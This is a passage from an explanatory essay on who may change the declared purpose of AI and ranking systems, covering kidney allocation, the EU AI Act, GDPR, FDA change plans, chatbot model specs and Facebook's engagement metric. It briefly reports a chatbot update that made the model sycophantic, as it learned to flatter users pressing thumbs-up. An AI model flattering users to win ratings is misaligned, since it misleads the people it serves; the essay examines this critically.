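The redesign began in 2003 and took about eleven years. Participation clearly helped to defeat the rule that maximized years of life. It also changed what people thought was fair. Robinson had expected that officials could simply measure public opinion, but he found that participants influenced one another over years of meetings. In his account, people were partly worn down and came to accept a compromise they had helped to make, which he doesn't describe as consensus.

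Conditions were unusually good for this. The people involved were a small community, and some activists were patients of the doctors making the policy. Dialysis patients spend about 12 hours a week in treatment, which gives them time to think about the system. The registry gave everybody the same understandable forecasts, so people could join the debate without their own statisticians. A chatbot company whose customers never meet would have to create most of these conditions deliberately.

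Even so, the people who took part were not a fair sample of those affected. Robinson suspects that those with time for a community meeting on a Tuesday evening are mostly patients with good care and resources. He thinks the transplant network did poorly here, and mentions participatory budgeting in Brazil, where organizers have provided child care and food. Patients whom no hospital had put on the waiting list had even less chance to be heard, and the debate hardly covered how people get onto the list.

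It hardly addressed geography either, although the zone a patient lived in affected their chances more than any other factor that wasn't supposed to matter. Wealthy patients could register in several zones and fly to wherever a kidney became available first. In November 2017, Miriam Holman, a New Yorker who urgently needed a lung, sued over the zones because a lung from nearby New Jersey could go to a less urgent patient there before anyone offered it to her. The network had kept the zones through a decade of deliberation about kidneys, but within a week of her lawsuit it began replacing them with circles around the donor's hospital.

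No party held all six powers in this story. Committees proposed rules, a board with a minority of patients and donors decided, a federal legal objection worked as a veto, and a court provided an appeal. Dividing the powers let the court correct something the participants had overlooked. It also let one plaintiff move faster than hundreds of people who had spent years on the rules. Robinson takes this as a warning that participation does not guarantee power.

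The network later addressed a measurement that had disadvantaged Black patients. Patients not yet on dialysis can start earning waiting time once their estimated kidney function falls low enough. Many laboratories used a formula that raised the estimate for Black patients, so some of them qualified later than other patients with the same test results. The network barred the race adjustment and had hospitals restore the waiting time that affected candidates had lost. Correcting the formula alone would have helped new patients but left those already on the list behind people they should have been ahead of.

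More recently, the network has asked people to weigh its goals against each other directly. Its own report, OPTN (2022), describes an exercise in which 431 people compared pairs of priorities, such as placing kidneys efficiently and rewarding time spent waiting. A committee then chooses which combinations the registry should simulate. This takes less work than a decade of meetings, but it reached very few people compared with the number on the waiting list. It also records people's existing opinions and gives them less chance to change each other's minds.

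### Easy to change or hard to change

An organization that can easily revise its AI system's purpose can change it to fit the metric. Any developer could then answer criticism as Optum did, by treating whatever its model predicts well as the purpose. A written purpose is little use to critics if the organization can rewrite it as soon as the results are bad.

When a purpose is hard to change, errors in it can persist. The kidney algorithm now coordinates about 15,000 transplants a year. Even at two-thirds of that rate, surgeons would have transplanted about 110,000 kidneys under the old rules during the redesign.

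How hard it should be to change a system's purpose depends partly on the quality of the proposals. Suppose an easy procedure accepts 90 percent of good changes and 60 percent of bad ones, while a hard procedure accepts 50 percent of good changes and 10 percent of bad ones. Assume also that a good change helps as much as a bad one harms. If half of 100 proposals are good, the easy procedure accepts 45 good and 30 bad changes, a net benefit of 15. The hard one accepts 25 good and 5 bad, a net benefit of 20. If 80 of the 100 are good, the net benefit is 60 with the easy procedure and 38 with the hard one. The hard procedure is better when fewer than about 56 percent of proposals are good. A team that has just missed its target is likely to make more bad proposals than usual, so an easy procedure is a poor choice at that point.

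One popular answer is to make purposes harder to change than metrics. *AI Alignment Has Two Problems. The Field Is Only Solving One* describes a similar arrangement at Arbitrum, an online organization whose members vote with digital tokens. A change to its constitution requires 4.5 percent participation and takes 37 days, compared with 3 percent and 27 days for an operational change. The essay's writer, a former Arbitrum employee, defends the delay because it forces people to argue for a change and gives others time to object. But the writer also reports that only about 10 percent of members took part, and that one funding plan passed because its supporters held the tokens. This is only one insider's account, but it suggests that a higher threshold can slow down a group that holds most of the votes without stopping it.

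The rule fits the parcel company well. If star ratings stop predicting deliveries, the team should be able to switch to another measure without reconsidering what the chatbot is for. A slow procedure would keep metrics in use after they had stopped being predictive.

The distinction between metric and purpose fits the kidney case badly. On paper, "years of life gained" and the date on which waiting time began were scoring metrics, yet changing them decided who would get off dialysis. Had the network treated them as technical adjustments, its staff could have made the most important moral choices in the system with the least scrutiny. A change should therefore go through the harder procedure, whatever its label, if it alters whom the system serves, which harms are acceptable, or how much one group's interests count against another's. A simulation of who would gain and lose, like the one the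 registry presented in Dallas, is a practical way to find out.

Adding a restriction should also be faster than removing one. A company should be able to stop its chatbot overnight from promising refunds, but removing the limit on false promises should take much longer. Restrictions can also do harm. People would die if kidney allocation were suspended, for example, so an emergency restriction should lapse after a few weeks unless the deciding body confirms it.

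An expiry date also helps when a purpose is hard to change. Hodel and Kotut's approvals last for a fixed period, and a declared purpose could likewise lapse after two or three years unless the deciding body renews it. Supporters of the old purpose would then have to make their case again instead of relying on the difficulty of changing it. Renewal can become a formality, so the body should have to publish the outcome evidence it considered and its reasons for rejecting any objections.

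## Who holds the right now under law and company rules

The bylaws of the American transplant network specify who decides the kidney algorithm's purpose. Few organizations have comparable rules for their AI systems. Product law, data protection law and company policy partly address the question, and they mostly leave the decision to the organization that sells or runs the system. The law then adds conditions, such as new tests, notice to the people concerned, or a regulator's permission.

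### Intended purpose in the EU AI Act

Most duties in the European Union's AI Act concern "high-risk" systems, a category that includes software for hiring and managing staff. The Act divides these duties between the provider, which develops a system and supplies it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. One organization can be both.

*Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, defines a system's intended purpose as "the use for which an AI system is intended by the provider", including the context and conditions of use. The evidence for that purpose is the provider's instructions, technical documentation, and promotional or sales materials.

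The provider holds the right to declare the system's purpose, regardless of what the deployer hopes the system will do. The provider's advertising also helps define that purpose. If a provider promises in a brochure that its software will find the patients who most need care, it can't easily claim later that the software was only meant to predict costs.

The definition is harder to apply to a chatbot that people use for tasks ranging from recipes to tax returns. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report by the think tank CERRE, notes that the intended purpose can be hard to identify in general-purpose systems and in agentic ones, which carry out tasks with some independence.

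Before supplying a high-risk system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment showing that the system meets the AI Act's requirements. A later "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. A change is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the first assessment and it either affects compliance or alters the assessed purpose. According to *Recital 128*, an explanatory passage on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk website, a high-risk system should count as new if its purpose changes.

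According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 43*, providers of most of the high-risk systems that the Act lists by use, including those for employment, conduct these assessments themselves, without any outside body. A substantial change requires a new assessment, even if the only user is the company that already has the system. For systems that continue to learn after launch, changes that the provider specified and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial.

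### From planning routes to rating couriers

Suppose a software firm sells the parcel company a tool that uses maps and traffic reports to estimate how long each delivery round will take. Its declared purpose, planning rounds, is not a high-risk use, so the tool doesn't need a conformity assessment.

In 2028, the parcel company's managers begin to compare each courier's actual times with the estimates, and use the difference to decide whose contracts to end. They haven't changed the code, but evaluating workers is a high-risk use. Under *Article 25*, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, a deployer that changes a system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk becomes its provider. The company now has to assess the tool, document it and monitor its effects. It would also have become a provider by putting its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifying one.

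The software firm is no longer the provider of this system, but it must still give the parcel company enough technical documentation to check compliance, explain the tool's known limitations and ways of failing, and provide access for testing. These duties don't apply if the firm had clearly specified that customers must not turn the tool into a high-risk system. A cautious vendor has good reason to add that restriction to its terms, and the parcel company would then have to assess another firm's software without help.

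A year later, the parcel company starts using the same scores to choose among former couriers who apply to come back. The tool was already high-risk, but the company had assessed it only for rating current staff. The new purpose is a substantial modification, so the company needs a second assessment.

The parcel chatbot's move into medicines would probably not trigger any of these rules, which only cover changes of purpose that bring a system into the high-risk category or occur within it. The chatbot's purpose has changed more than the route planner's code ever did, but answering questions about deliveries is still not a high-risk use. Under these rules, a company can otherwise change a system's purpose as often as it likes.

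### When the EU rules start to apply

In 2026, EU lawmakers postponed much of this. Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the amending law, which entered into force on 27 July 2026. The main rules for high-risk systems now apply from these dates:

| Type of high-risk system | Date |
|---|---|
| Systems that the Act lists by use, such as those for employment | 2 December 2027 |
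| Systems that are part of certain regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The postponement expressly covers only the sections that define high-risk systems, set their requirements, and assign duties to providers and deployers. The articles on conformity assessment and monitoring are in other parts of the Act, but they have little practical effect before these dates because they depend on the postponed definition of high-risk.

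For systems already in use when the rules begin, the Act applies only if their design changes significantly after that date. If the parcel company began rating couriers in November 2027, it could argue that it had no obligations under the rules until it next redesigned the tool. A recital quoted by Mishcon de Reya, a law firm, refers to significant changes in "design or intended purpose", but the amended article mentions only design. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

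### Using old data for a new purpose

The AI Act leaves the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, in force. The GDPR regulates the purpose of using personal data, which is narrower than the purpose of a system, but it applies whether or not the system is high-risk.

An organization must collect personal data for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes, and may not go on to use the data in a way that is incompatible with them. If it wants to use the data for something new, without consent or a law that allows the new use, it has to consider at least five things:

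- any link between the old purpose and the new one;
- the context in which it collected the data, especially its relationship with the people concerned;
- the nature of the data, including whether it concerns sensitive matters such as health;
- the possible consequences for those people;
- any safeguards, such as encryption.

Suppose the route planner recorded couriers' locations to update its traffic estimates. Using these records to plan next month's rounds is close to the original purpose and harms no particular courier, but using them to choose whom to dismiss is much harder to defend. The couriers supplied the data to get directions, and they could lose their jobs at a company they depend on for income. Consent would not easily solve the problem, because a courier may not feel free to refuse.

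The organization applies this test itself, at least at first, and the people affected have no part in the decision. But it must tell them about the new purpose before using their data for it, and they can challenge the decision by complaining to a data protection authority or going to court.

### Planned changes to American medical devices

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must authorize many medical devices before they go on sale. A manufacturer generally must apply again before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. This is awkward for AI software that improves with retraining, so a December 2022 law lets the FDA authorize a predetermined change control plan along with the device. Changes that follow the plan need no new application.

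The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides the plan into three parts, which the 2025 edition keeps. The first describes the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make. The second, the modification protocol, sets out how the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce each change, including the results the change must achieve. The third assesses the benefits and risks.

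Suppose a company sells software that flags possible collapsed lungs on chest X-rays for a radiologist to check. Its FDA-authorized plan allows it to retrain the software on images from new scanners if the new version finds at least 95 percent of collapsed lungs in an independent set of test images. If the new version finds 96 percent and the company has followed the rest of the protocol, it can release the update and record what it did. If the new version finds 94 percent, the company can't release it under the plan. It also can't lower the threshold on its own, because changing the plan requires the FDA's authorization.

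Like most FDA guidance, this document is not legally binding. But if a manufacturer departs from an authorized plan, its device generally becomes "adulterated" and "misbranded" under the law, and the FDA can seek to have it seized. Changes too small to require an application don't need to be in the plan.

A change of intended use normally falls outside such a plan. An FDA draft quoted in RAPS's *FDA issues much-anticipated PCCP draft guidance* requires planned changes to keep the device within its intended use. In *Small Change*, Baumhardt (2025) reports some leeway on the related indications for use, which describe the patients and conditions a device is for. The X-ray company could not use its plan to let the software clear images without a radiologist seeing them.

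This follows from how the FDA judges devices. In one common route to market, a manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The FDA first decides whether the two have the same intended use, and expects to review the plan mainly after that. A plan that changed the intended use would undo the finding its own approval depended on. The evidence would also no longer fit, because tests of how well the software helps a radiologist give little information about how safe it would be to remove the radiologist.

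The law also limits gradual drift from one product to the next. If a new device relies on an older one that has changed under a plan, the FDA compares it with the older device as it was before those changes. Otherwise each generation could be slightly worse than the last, and nobody would notice the total decline. But a changed version can serve as the standard for comparison once the FDA has cleared it in a later application.

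Most manufacturers of AI-enabled devices had no predetermined change control plan (PCCP), according to a research letter by Patryk Dabek and colleagues that examined devices from 2023 to 2025. RAPS covered the letter in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*.

### Who can amend the Model Spec and Claude's constitution

General-purpose chatbots face no equivalent of the FDA's authorization. OpenAI's Model Spec is the nearest thing ChatGPT has to a declared purpose. Anthropic's counterpart, which it calls a constitution, describes the values and behavior it wants from its Claude models.

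OpenAI writes and amends the Model Spec. It published the first version in May 2024 and keeps dated versions and a log of changes online. In February 2025, it gave up its copyright in the text, so anyone may copy and improve it. But only OpenAI decides which version it uses to train its models.

Anthropic published a new constitution, free of copyright, in January 2026 and expects to keep revising it. The company asks outside experts and its own models for comments but makes the decisions itself. The constitution applies to Anthropic's main, generally available models, but some specialized models may follow different rules.

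The public can read both documents, and the companies could change them at any time. In terms of the six powers, outsiders can propose an amendment but cannot decide on it or veto it.

Outsiders can compel somewhat more when a developer has a legal duty. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. If a developer materially changes its framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. A developer that told its chatbot to be more flattering would not have to publish anything under that rule.

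In the EU, the 2026 amendments make the Commission's AI Office the supervisor of most systems whose provider also built the underlying general-purpose model. The law, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, lets the AI Office act on a complaint, inspect premises, demand access to a system, and order a company to keep relevant documents. It can also impose daily penalties of up to 5 percent of average daily income or turnover on a company that refuses to comply. But the AI Office can use these powers only to enforce the AI Act, which contains no general duty to give a chatbot a good purpose or to keep the one it has.

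### What public input has changed

Both companies have asked members of the public what their models should do. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, ran Collective Constitutional AI, in which about 1,000 Americans proposed rules for a chatbot and voted on one another's proposals. They used an online platform that identifies statements with support across groups that otherwise disagree. The researchers removed duplicates and irrelevant statements and turned the rest into a list of principles. About half of these overlapped with Anthropic's existing principles.

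They then trained one model on the public's principles and another on Anthropic's. The two did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and the public's model showed less bias on a test covering nine social characteristics, such as age and disability. This is decent evidence that public input need not make a model less capable, but it doesn't show that the public would prefer the resulting model in daily use.

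In 2024, Anthropic added one principle from the public's list, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution of its Claude 3 models. The participants had voted on the proposals, but Anthropic decided which to adopt.

In OpenAI's 2025 collective alignment work, more than 1,000 people in various countries ranked possible answers to sensitive questions and explained their choices. OpenAI compared their rankings with those of a model that applied the Model Spec, and turned the disagreements into proposed amendments. Its staff adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest.

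Comparing answers is probably easier for most people than drafting rules, and it can reveal where a sensible-sounding rule gives answers that people dislike. But the staff had to infer each rule from the rankings, and several rules can explain the same ranking. The staff therefore had considerable influence over the proposals attributed to the public, as well as over the final decision.

Neither exercise gave participants a right to appeal or to insist on another round. A thousand people is also a small sample of those a global chatbot affects. The exercises gave the companies useful advice and led to changes in the text in at least some cases, but the companies kept the right to revise it.

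### Boards, trusts and attorneys general

OpenAI and Anthropic have unusual structures meant to keep commercial pressure from overriding each company's public mission. OpenAI began as a nonprofit. When it restructured in October 2025, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the for-profit company. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, agreed not to oppose the restructuring if it met certain conditions. One requires directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns, on questions of safety and security.

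Anthropic's board answers partly to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company.

| Body | Powers over a purpose | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | Appoints and removes the for-profit company's directors; its safety committee can halt a release | Relies on the company's staff for most of its information |
| Attorneys general | Can go to court to enforce the nonprofit's charitable purpose and the conditions of the restructuring | Cannot write the Model Spec or choose what training rewards |
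| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Can elect and remove a majority of Anthropic's directors | Does not edit the constitution; a large enough majority of shareholders can change its powers without the trustees' consent |

These bodies mainly protect a company's mission, which is much broader than a product's declared purpose. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. Almost any chatbot is compatible with that mission, so an attorney general would struggle to show in court that a particular reward signal violated it.

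The power to replace directors is more flexible because it doesn't require anyone to prove a breach, but it is slow and drastic. A trustee who thinks Claude's training rewards the wrong thing can complain to the board and, if that fails, help elect a new board. That might be worth doing over a persistent problem, but hardly over a single update. The Foundation's committee can act faster because it can stop a release, but someone first has to tell it that something is wrong.

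### When the metric takes over and the purpose stays the same

Most of these rules apply when an organization announces a new use, releases a changed device, reuses personal data or amends a document, but a proxy metric can displace an AI system's goal without any of these happening.

A rule requiring OpenAI to publish every amendment to its Model Spec would not have warned anyone about the sycophantic update of April 2025. OpenAI released that update without amending the Spec, which already discouraged sycophancy. Critics could judge the company against the published text, but it gave them no right to have the update withdrawn.

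The EU's duty of post-market monitoring is the rule that comes closest to covering such cases. AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72* requires the provider of a high-risk system to actively collect and analyze data on the system's performance for as long as it is in use. The Act defines performance as the system's ability to achieve its intended purpose. Together, these provisions seem to require evidence about the purpose itself, regardless of the proxy metric. Under AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 155*, monitoring is meant to let providers improve their systems or correct them in time.

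In practice, the duty may require less than that. Suppose the parcel company's purpose for the courier tool is "to identify couriers who deliver reliably", and its metric is minutes per parcel. Over a year, the average falls from 4.0 minutes to 3.2, while lost and damaged parcels rise from 2 in every 100 to 5. The Act doesn't specify whether the company's monitoring plan must use minutes, which would show an improvement, or lost and damaged parcels, which would show a failure. Article 72 also ties the data to continued compliance with the Act's requirements, so a company could argue that it has to check its documentation and error rates but not whether the tool serves its purpose. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to issue guidance with a template for monitoring plans. Requiring at least one measure of outcomes in that template, independent of the metric used for training or management,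 would largely solve this problem.

The parcel company would also be monitoring itself. Now that it is the tool's provider, it writes the purpose, chooses the evidence and carries out any new assessment. It also saves money when couriers hurry. A narrow purpose makes the monitoring even easier to satisfy. If the company had declared that the tool exists "to measure delivery speed", the tool would meet that purpose perfectly.

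Some of the evidence that could contradict a system's purpose is legally sensitive. The hospital in the health-care case could detect the gap between Black and white patients only because it had recorded their race. The 2026 amendments allow providers of high-risk systems to process such data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Among other conditions, providers must limit access to the data and eventually delete it. Providers of other systems may do the same in narrower circumstances. This permission does not require providers to check for bias.

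Retraining on a proxy might count as a substantial modification if the provider had not planned for it and it made the system less accurate or less safe. But this rule can apply only after someone notices the effect, and a company that watches only the proxy won't notice it. The rule also doesn't apply if managers change how they use a score without changing the system or its declared purpose. The FDA's plans have a similar weakness. The X-ray company can't lower its 95 percent threshold after a bad result, which is a real protection, but the threshold only measures performance on test images. The software could pass every test while radiologists who had come to rely on it missed other diseases.

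Lawmakers can regulate what a system does regardless of its stated purpose, as they did in the 2026 amendments. From 2 December 2026, the amendments ban supplying AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems intended to generate such material. It also covers systems whose design makes it a foreseeable and reproducible result, unless they have reasonable safeguards, so a developer can't avoid the ban by declaring a harmless purpose.

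That approach suits a harm that people can define in advance and recognize. Writing a list of forbidden outcomes for every parcel company and hospital would be much harder. An older ban in the Act covers techniques that distort people's behavior, even if that was not the aim, but only if the harm is significant and the technique is subliminal or purposefully manipulative or deceptive. That ban would be hard to apply to a chatbot that learned to flatter because its users pressed the thumbs-up button.

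## Choosing, making and checking the revision

The organization that sells or runs an AI system is mostly free under the law to set the system's purpose, so it also has to decide what to do when the results are disappointing. Changing the purpose is one option, but it should rarely be the first one tried.

### An order for the diagnosis

Suppose the parcel company's records show that the share of customers who get their parcel or a refund within 14 days has fallen from 90 to 80 percent. The company should ask four questions, in this order:

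1. Is the outcome evidence sound? A new warehouse system may be logging deliveries several days late.
2. Is the system failing its metric? If the star rating has fallen too, an update may have stopped the chatbot from reading tracking numbers.
3. Is the metric failing the purpose? If the rating has held steady or risen while fewer customers get their parcels, it no longer stands for what the company wants.
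4. Is the purpose wrong? A customer waiting for medicine may need a replacement tomorrow, and a refund within 14 days is little use to her.

The order of the checks matters because a fault early in the list can look like one further down. If the warehouse logs deliveries late, a good rating will no longer seem to match outcomes. Rewriting the purpose first would also remove the standard that the other checks depend on. A company that finds one fault should still finish the list, since a chatbot can misread tracking numbers and optimize for the wrong rating at the same time. But if the system may be doing serious harm, the company should suspend it before diagnosing it.

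| Finding | Remedy |
|---|---|
| The outcome evidence is unsound | Correct the records before changing anything else |
| The system misses its metric, and the metric still tracks outcomes | Repair the system |
| The metric never tracked outcomes | Replace the metric |
| The metric tracked outcomes until the developer trained on it | Reduce the optimization pressure, and keep the metric only for monitoring |
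| The purpose leaves out people or harms that matter, or needs have changed | Revise the purpose |
| No remedy brings the harm down to an acceptable level | Withdraw the system |

Organizations tend to overlook the option of withdrawing a system, because the people who work on it are there to improve it. They should compare the repaired system with whatever would replace it. If human staff resolve 85 percent of missing-parcel cases in time and the repaired chatbot resolves 82 percent, the company needs some other reason to keep the chatbot, such as serving customers who want help at night.

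### Correcting performance or questioning the aim

The organizational theorists Chris Argyris and Donald Schön distinguished single-loop learning, in which people correct their performance without questioning the aim, from double-loop learning, in which they also question the aim and the assumptions behind it. The usual example of a single loop is a thermostat that turns on the heating whenever a room gets too cold. Asking whether the thermostat is set to the right temperature is double-loop learning.

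Repairing the chatbot is single-loop learning, and revising its purpose is double-loop learning. Replacing the metric could be either, depending on who does it. Managers who keep the purpose in mind can treat a new metric as just a better measure, but a team whose whole job has been to raise the star rating has to question its aim to drop the rating. This may be why organizations find it so hard to replace a metric even when nobody disputes the evidence against it.

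Double-loop learning, which questions the aim itself, can become a way to avoid meeting targets if an organization does it after every miss. The diagnosis guards against this by leaving the question about purpose until after the other three. It doesn't determine whether a proposed new purpose is good.

### When a change of purpose is justified

Suppose the parcel company keeps missing its 14-day target while its star rating climbs. A manager proposes a new purpose, "to keep customers with delivery problems well informed", and says customers now value this. Four tests help determine whether this is a better purpose or an excuse for the metric.

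The reasons for the change should not depend on the metric's success. The manager's evidence is that customers give high ratings to chats that keep them informed, but those ratings are the metric itself. By contrast, pharmacies' reports that patients are missing doses would be an equally good reason to put medicines first if the rating had fallen. It also helps to ask whether the manager would have proposed the change in a year when the company met its target. The answer isn't decisive, since missing the target may have made her look closely for the first time.

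People outside the organization who have no stake in the answer should be able to check the evidence, including customers' records, though the company need not publish those records. The people harmed by the change should consent to it or, if there are too many to ask, someone who did not propose the change should review it for them. Here, they are the customers who would get neither parcel nor refund, even if they were kept well informed.

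Finally, the company should keep the old purpose on record, with its dates and results, and keep reporting against it for a while. This is probably the hardest of the four tests to pass dishonestly. A manager can find an independent-sounding reason and a friendly reviewer, but it is hard to explain away published results that keep getting worse when measured against the old purpose.

### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

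In January 2018, Facebook changed the purpose of its News Feed, the personalized list of posts that most users see first. The company's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that he was changing product teams' goal from helping people find relevant content to helping them have more meaningful social interactions (Fortune, 2018). He cited research suggesting that contact with other people was better for well-being than passively watching videos, and he expected the time people spent on Facebook to fall.

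Mosseri (2018) explained in *Bringing People Closer Together* that Facebook would predict which posts a user might want to discuss with friends and rank those posts higher. It would put posts from friends and family before those from publishers and businesses, and continue to demote "engagement bait", posts that goad people into commenting.

Facebook also had a commercial reason for the change. According to WGBH's *We're spending less time on Facebook and Mark Zuckerberg says that's great* (2018), Zuckerberg said that time spent interacting was more profitable than time spent passively. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal investigation based on internal documents, adds that likes, comments and reshares had declined through 2017 and that staff feared users would eventually leave. Zuckerberg had not emphasized either point.

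To measure meaningful social interactions, or MSI, Facebook gave each kind of interaction a number of points:

| Interaction | Points in early 2018 |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

A comment of about five words counted as significant. The total then shrank if the people involved were not close. Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, a CNN report on the same documents, gives a multiplier of 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. The two reports disagree about replies to event invitations. Metz lists an RSVP at 15 points, whereas Hagey and Horwitz list a reply to an invitation at five and a "significant" RSVP at 30. Press coverage often singled out the five points for the "angry" emoji, but Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* points out that "love", "haha", "wow" and "sad"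 had the same extra weight.

The formula scored comments without regard to whether they were kind, so a political insult could outscore a photograph of a new baby. In an invented example, the photograph gets 60 likes and five significant comments from close friends. If these count in full, it earns 60 + 5 × 30 = 210 points. The insult gets 20 angry reactions and 30 significant comments, all between strangers. After the discount for strangers, it earns 0.3 × (20 × 5 + 30 × 30) = 300 points.

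Facebook built the first version of the metric in just over a month. According to Metz, it surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about the feedback they found meaningful. They cared more about whom they interacted with than about the type of interaction, and many put little value on having their posts reshared, yet even a bare reshare earned five times as many points as a like. Facebook also based the weights on experiments that gave some posts extra likes or comments, using the results to predict how many more posts people would write. So the points partly measured what kept people posting, which was the problem the company already had. Under the diagnosis, the metric seems to have been poor from the start.

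### What Facebook learned and which faults it fixed

The change did some of what Zuckerberg had promised. Hagey and Horwitz cite a memo reporting that content from close connections was more trustworthy, and that users found it more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances. But staff concluded that the harm from weighting comments and reshares outweighed these benefits. In repeated surveys in the summer of 2018, many users said their feeds had got worse.

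That autumn the chief executive of BuzzFeed, an online publisher, complained that divisive posts were spreading while its other work went unseen. BuzzFeed had lost traffic, so he had an interest in the matter. But in November a Facebook researcher looked at 13 other popular publishers and domains and found that their posts, too, got more clicks when they had more negative comments. In April 2019, Facebook researchers reported that a political party in Poland estimated that the new ranking had led it to increase its share of negative posts from half to 80 percent. This was the party's own explanation, and parties have other reasons to attack their opponents.

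Facebook reduced the weights in several steps. In the spring of 2020 it cut one part of the formula for posts about civic matters and health, after early tests had shown that this reduced false content. That part boosted a post if the algorithm predicted that people further down a chain of reshares would comment on it or share it. Facebook also lowered the weight of the angry emoji to 1.5 points and then, around October 2020, to zero. Nieman Lab (2021) reports that users then received less misinformation and were no less active. But according to the planning document that Metz describes, staff chose between zero and half a point after asking the communications team which would be easier to defend in public.

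The company responded faster to a loss of users than to warnings about negativity. In April 2018 it found that the new metric was reducing the number of daily users on Android phones in India, and by the end of September it had moved 11 countries to a mixture of MSI and more video. The warnings about negativity reached management by November 2018, but the cut for civic and health posts came about a year and a half later. Lost users are easier to count than lost civility, which may explain some of the difference.

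In April 2020, Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, proposed extending the cut to other kinds of posts. She wrote in a memo, quoted by Hagey and Horwitz, that Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea but would not launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". Refusing to reduce MSI would have been reasonable if it had still been good evidence of meaningful interaction, but by then Facebook's own researchers had spent more than a year documenting that it rewarded hostility. Facebook was in effect letting the metric block a change meant to serve the metric's original purpose. In 2021 the company said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts.

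Facebook defended the purpose throughout. In a statement in Fox Business' *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history*, it said that the change's name stated its goal, which was to improve people's experience by favoring posts that inspire interactions. A spokesman told the Journal that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. That is a fair answer to anyone who blames the ranking for those divisions, but Facebook's researchers had made the narrower claim that the formula rewarded hostile posts. Lars Backstrom, the engineer in charge of ranking, addressed their claim more directly, saying that people will exploit any optimization in some ways and that a team was there to find and reduce the damage.

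The 2018 change met some of the four tests better than others. The old purpose was well recorded, because Zuckerberg named both the old goal and the new one. The research on well-being gave a reason for the change that didn't depend on any metric, though the decline in comments would probably have led to some change anyway. Outsiders could not see the evidence until an employee, Frances Haugen, disclosed the documents. Facebook warned publishers that their traffic might fall but gave them no review. It is also unclear whether Facebook gave up user time as promised. Hagey and Horwitz report that time on the platform fell as predicted, while Metz cites an internal note that recorded a rise in time spent looking at the News Feed. Both could be true, since the feed is only part of the platform.

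### Ranking by what people say they want

Facebook inferred what people found meaningful from their behavior, but a platform could ask them instead. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested how much difference asking would make on Twitter, now X, in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*.

In February 2023, Milli and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users. For each one, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent from accounts the person followed. The algorithm ranked tweets by predicted engagement, such as replies and retweets. Every participant saw the tweets from both feeds mixed in random order, described each one, and said whether they wanted to see others like it. The researchers had registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance.

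The table gives the effect of engagement ranking compared with the chronological feed. The unit is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely ratings varied in the chronological feed.

| Outcome | Effect of engagement ranking |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility toward political opponents | +0.24 |
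| Readers' opinion of the other side after reading | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

Overall, people wanted the algorithm's tweets very slightly more than the chronological ones, but they wanted its political tweets less. Comparing the two feeds rules out one alternative explanation, that people see angry tweets only because they follow angry accounts.

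Milli and colleagues then built a third feed for each person from the ten tweets that person most wanted, out of the roughly 20 they had rated. Its tweets were less angry, less partisan and happier than those in the engagement feed. But nearly all of the reduction in partisanship came from dropping tweets by the other side. Tweets attacking the reader's own side became rarer, while tweets attacking the other side stayed about as common. Readers' opinions of the two sides did not differ significantly between this feed and the engagement feed.

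This third feed was an exploratory simulation. The researchers already knew what each person thought of each tweet, which a platform would have to predict from scarce survey answers. But the pool of tweets was small, and the engagement ranking had selected about half of them, which put the simulated feed at a disadvantage. A variant that broke ties in favor of less hostile tweets greatly reduced hostility without increasing the share of tweets from the reader's own side.

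The audit answers the third question in the order of diagnosis. If a feed's purpose is to show people what they want, engagement serves that purpose badly for political content. The simulation raises the fourth question, because people who get exactly what they want may see fewer posts from their opponents and just as much abuse of them. Surveys of individual tweets can't settle whether a feed should also help citizens understand one another, so somebody has to decide that and state the decision openly.

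The audit also doesn't show that engagement ranking makes people permanently more hostile. Milli and colleagues cite an experiment on Facebook and Instagram, lasting up to three months, that found no significant effect of the ranking on polarization. That experiment could not measure how the people who write posts adapt to the ranking, which is the effect the Polish party described.

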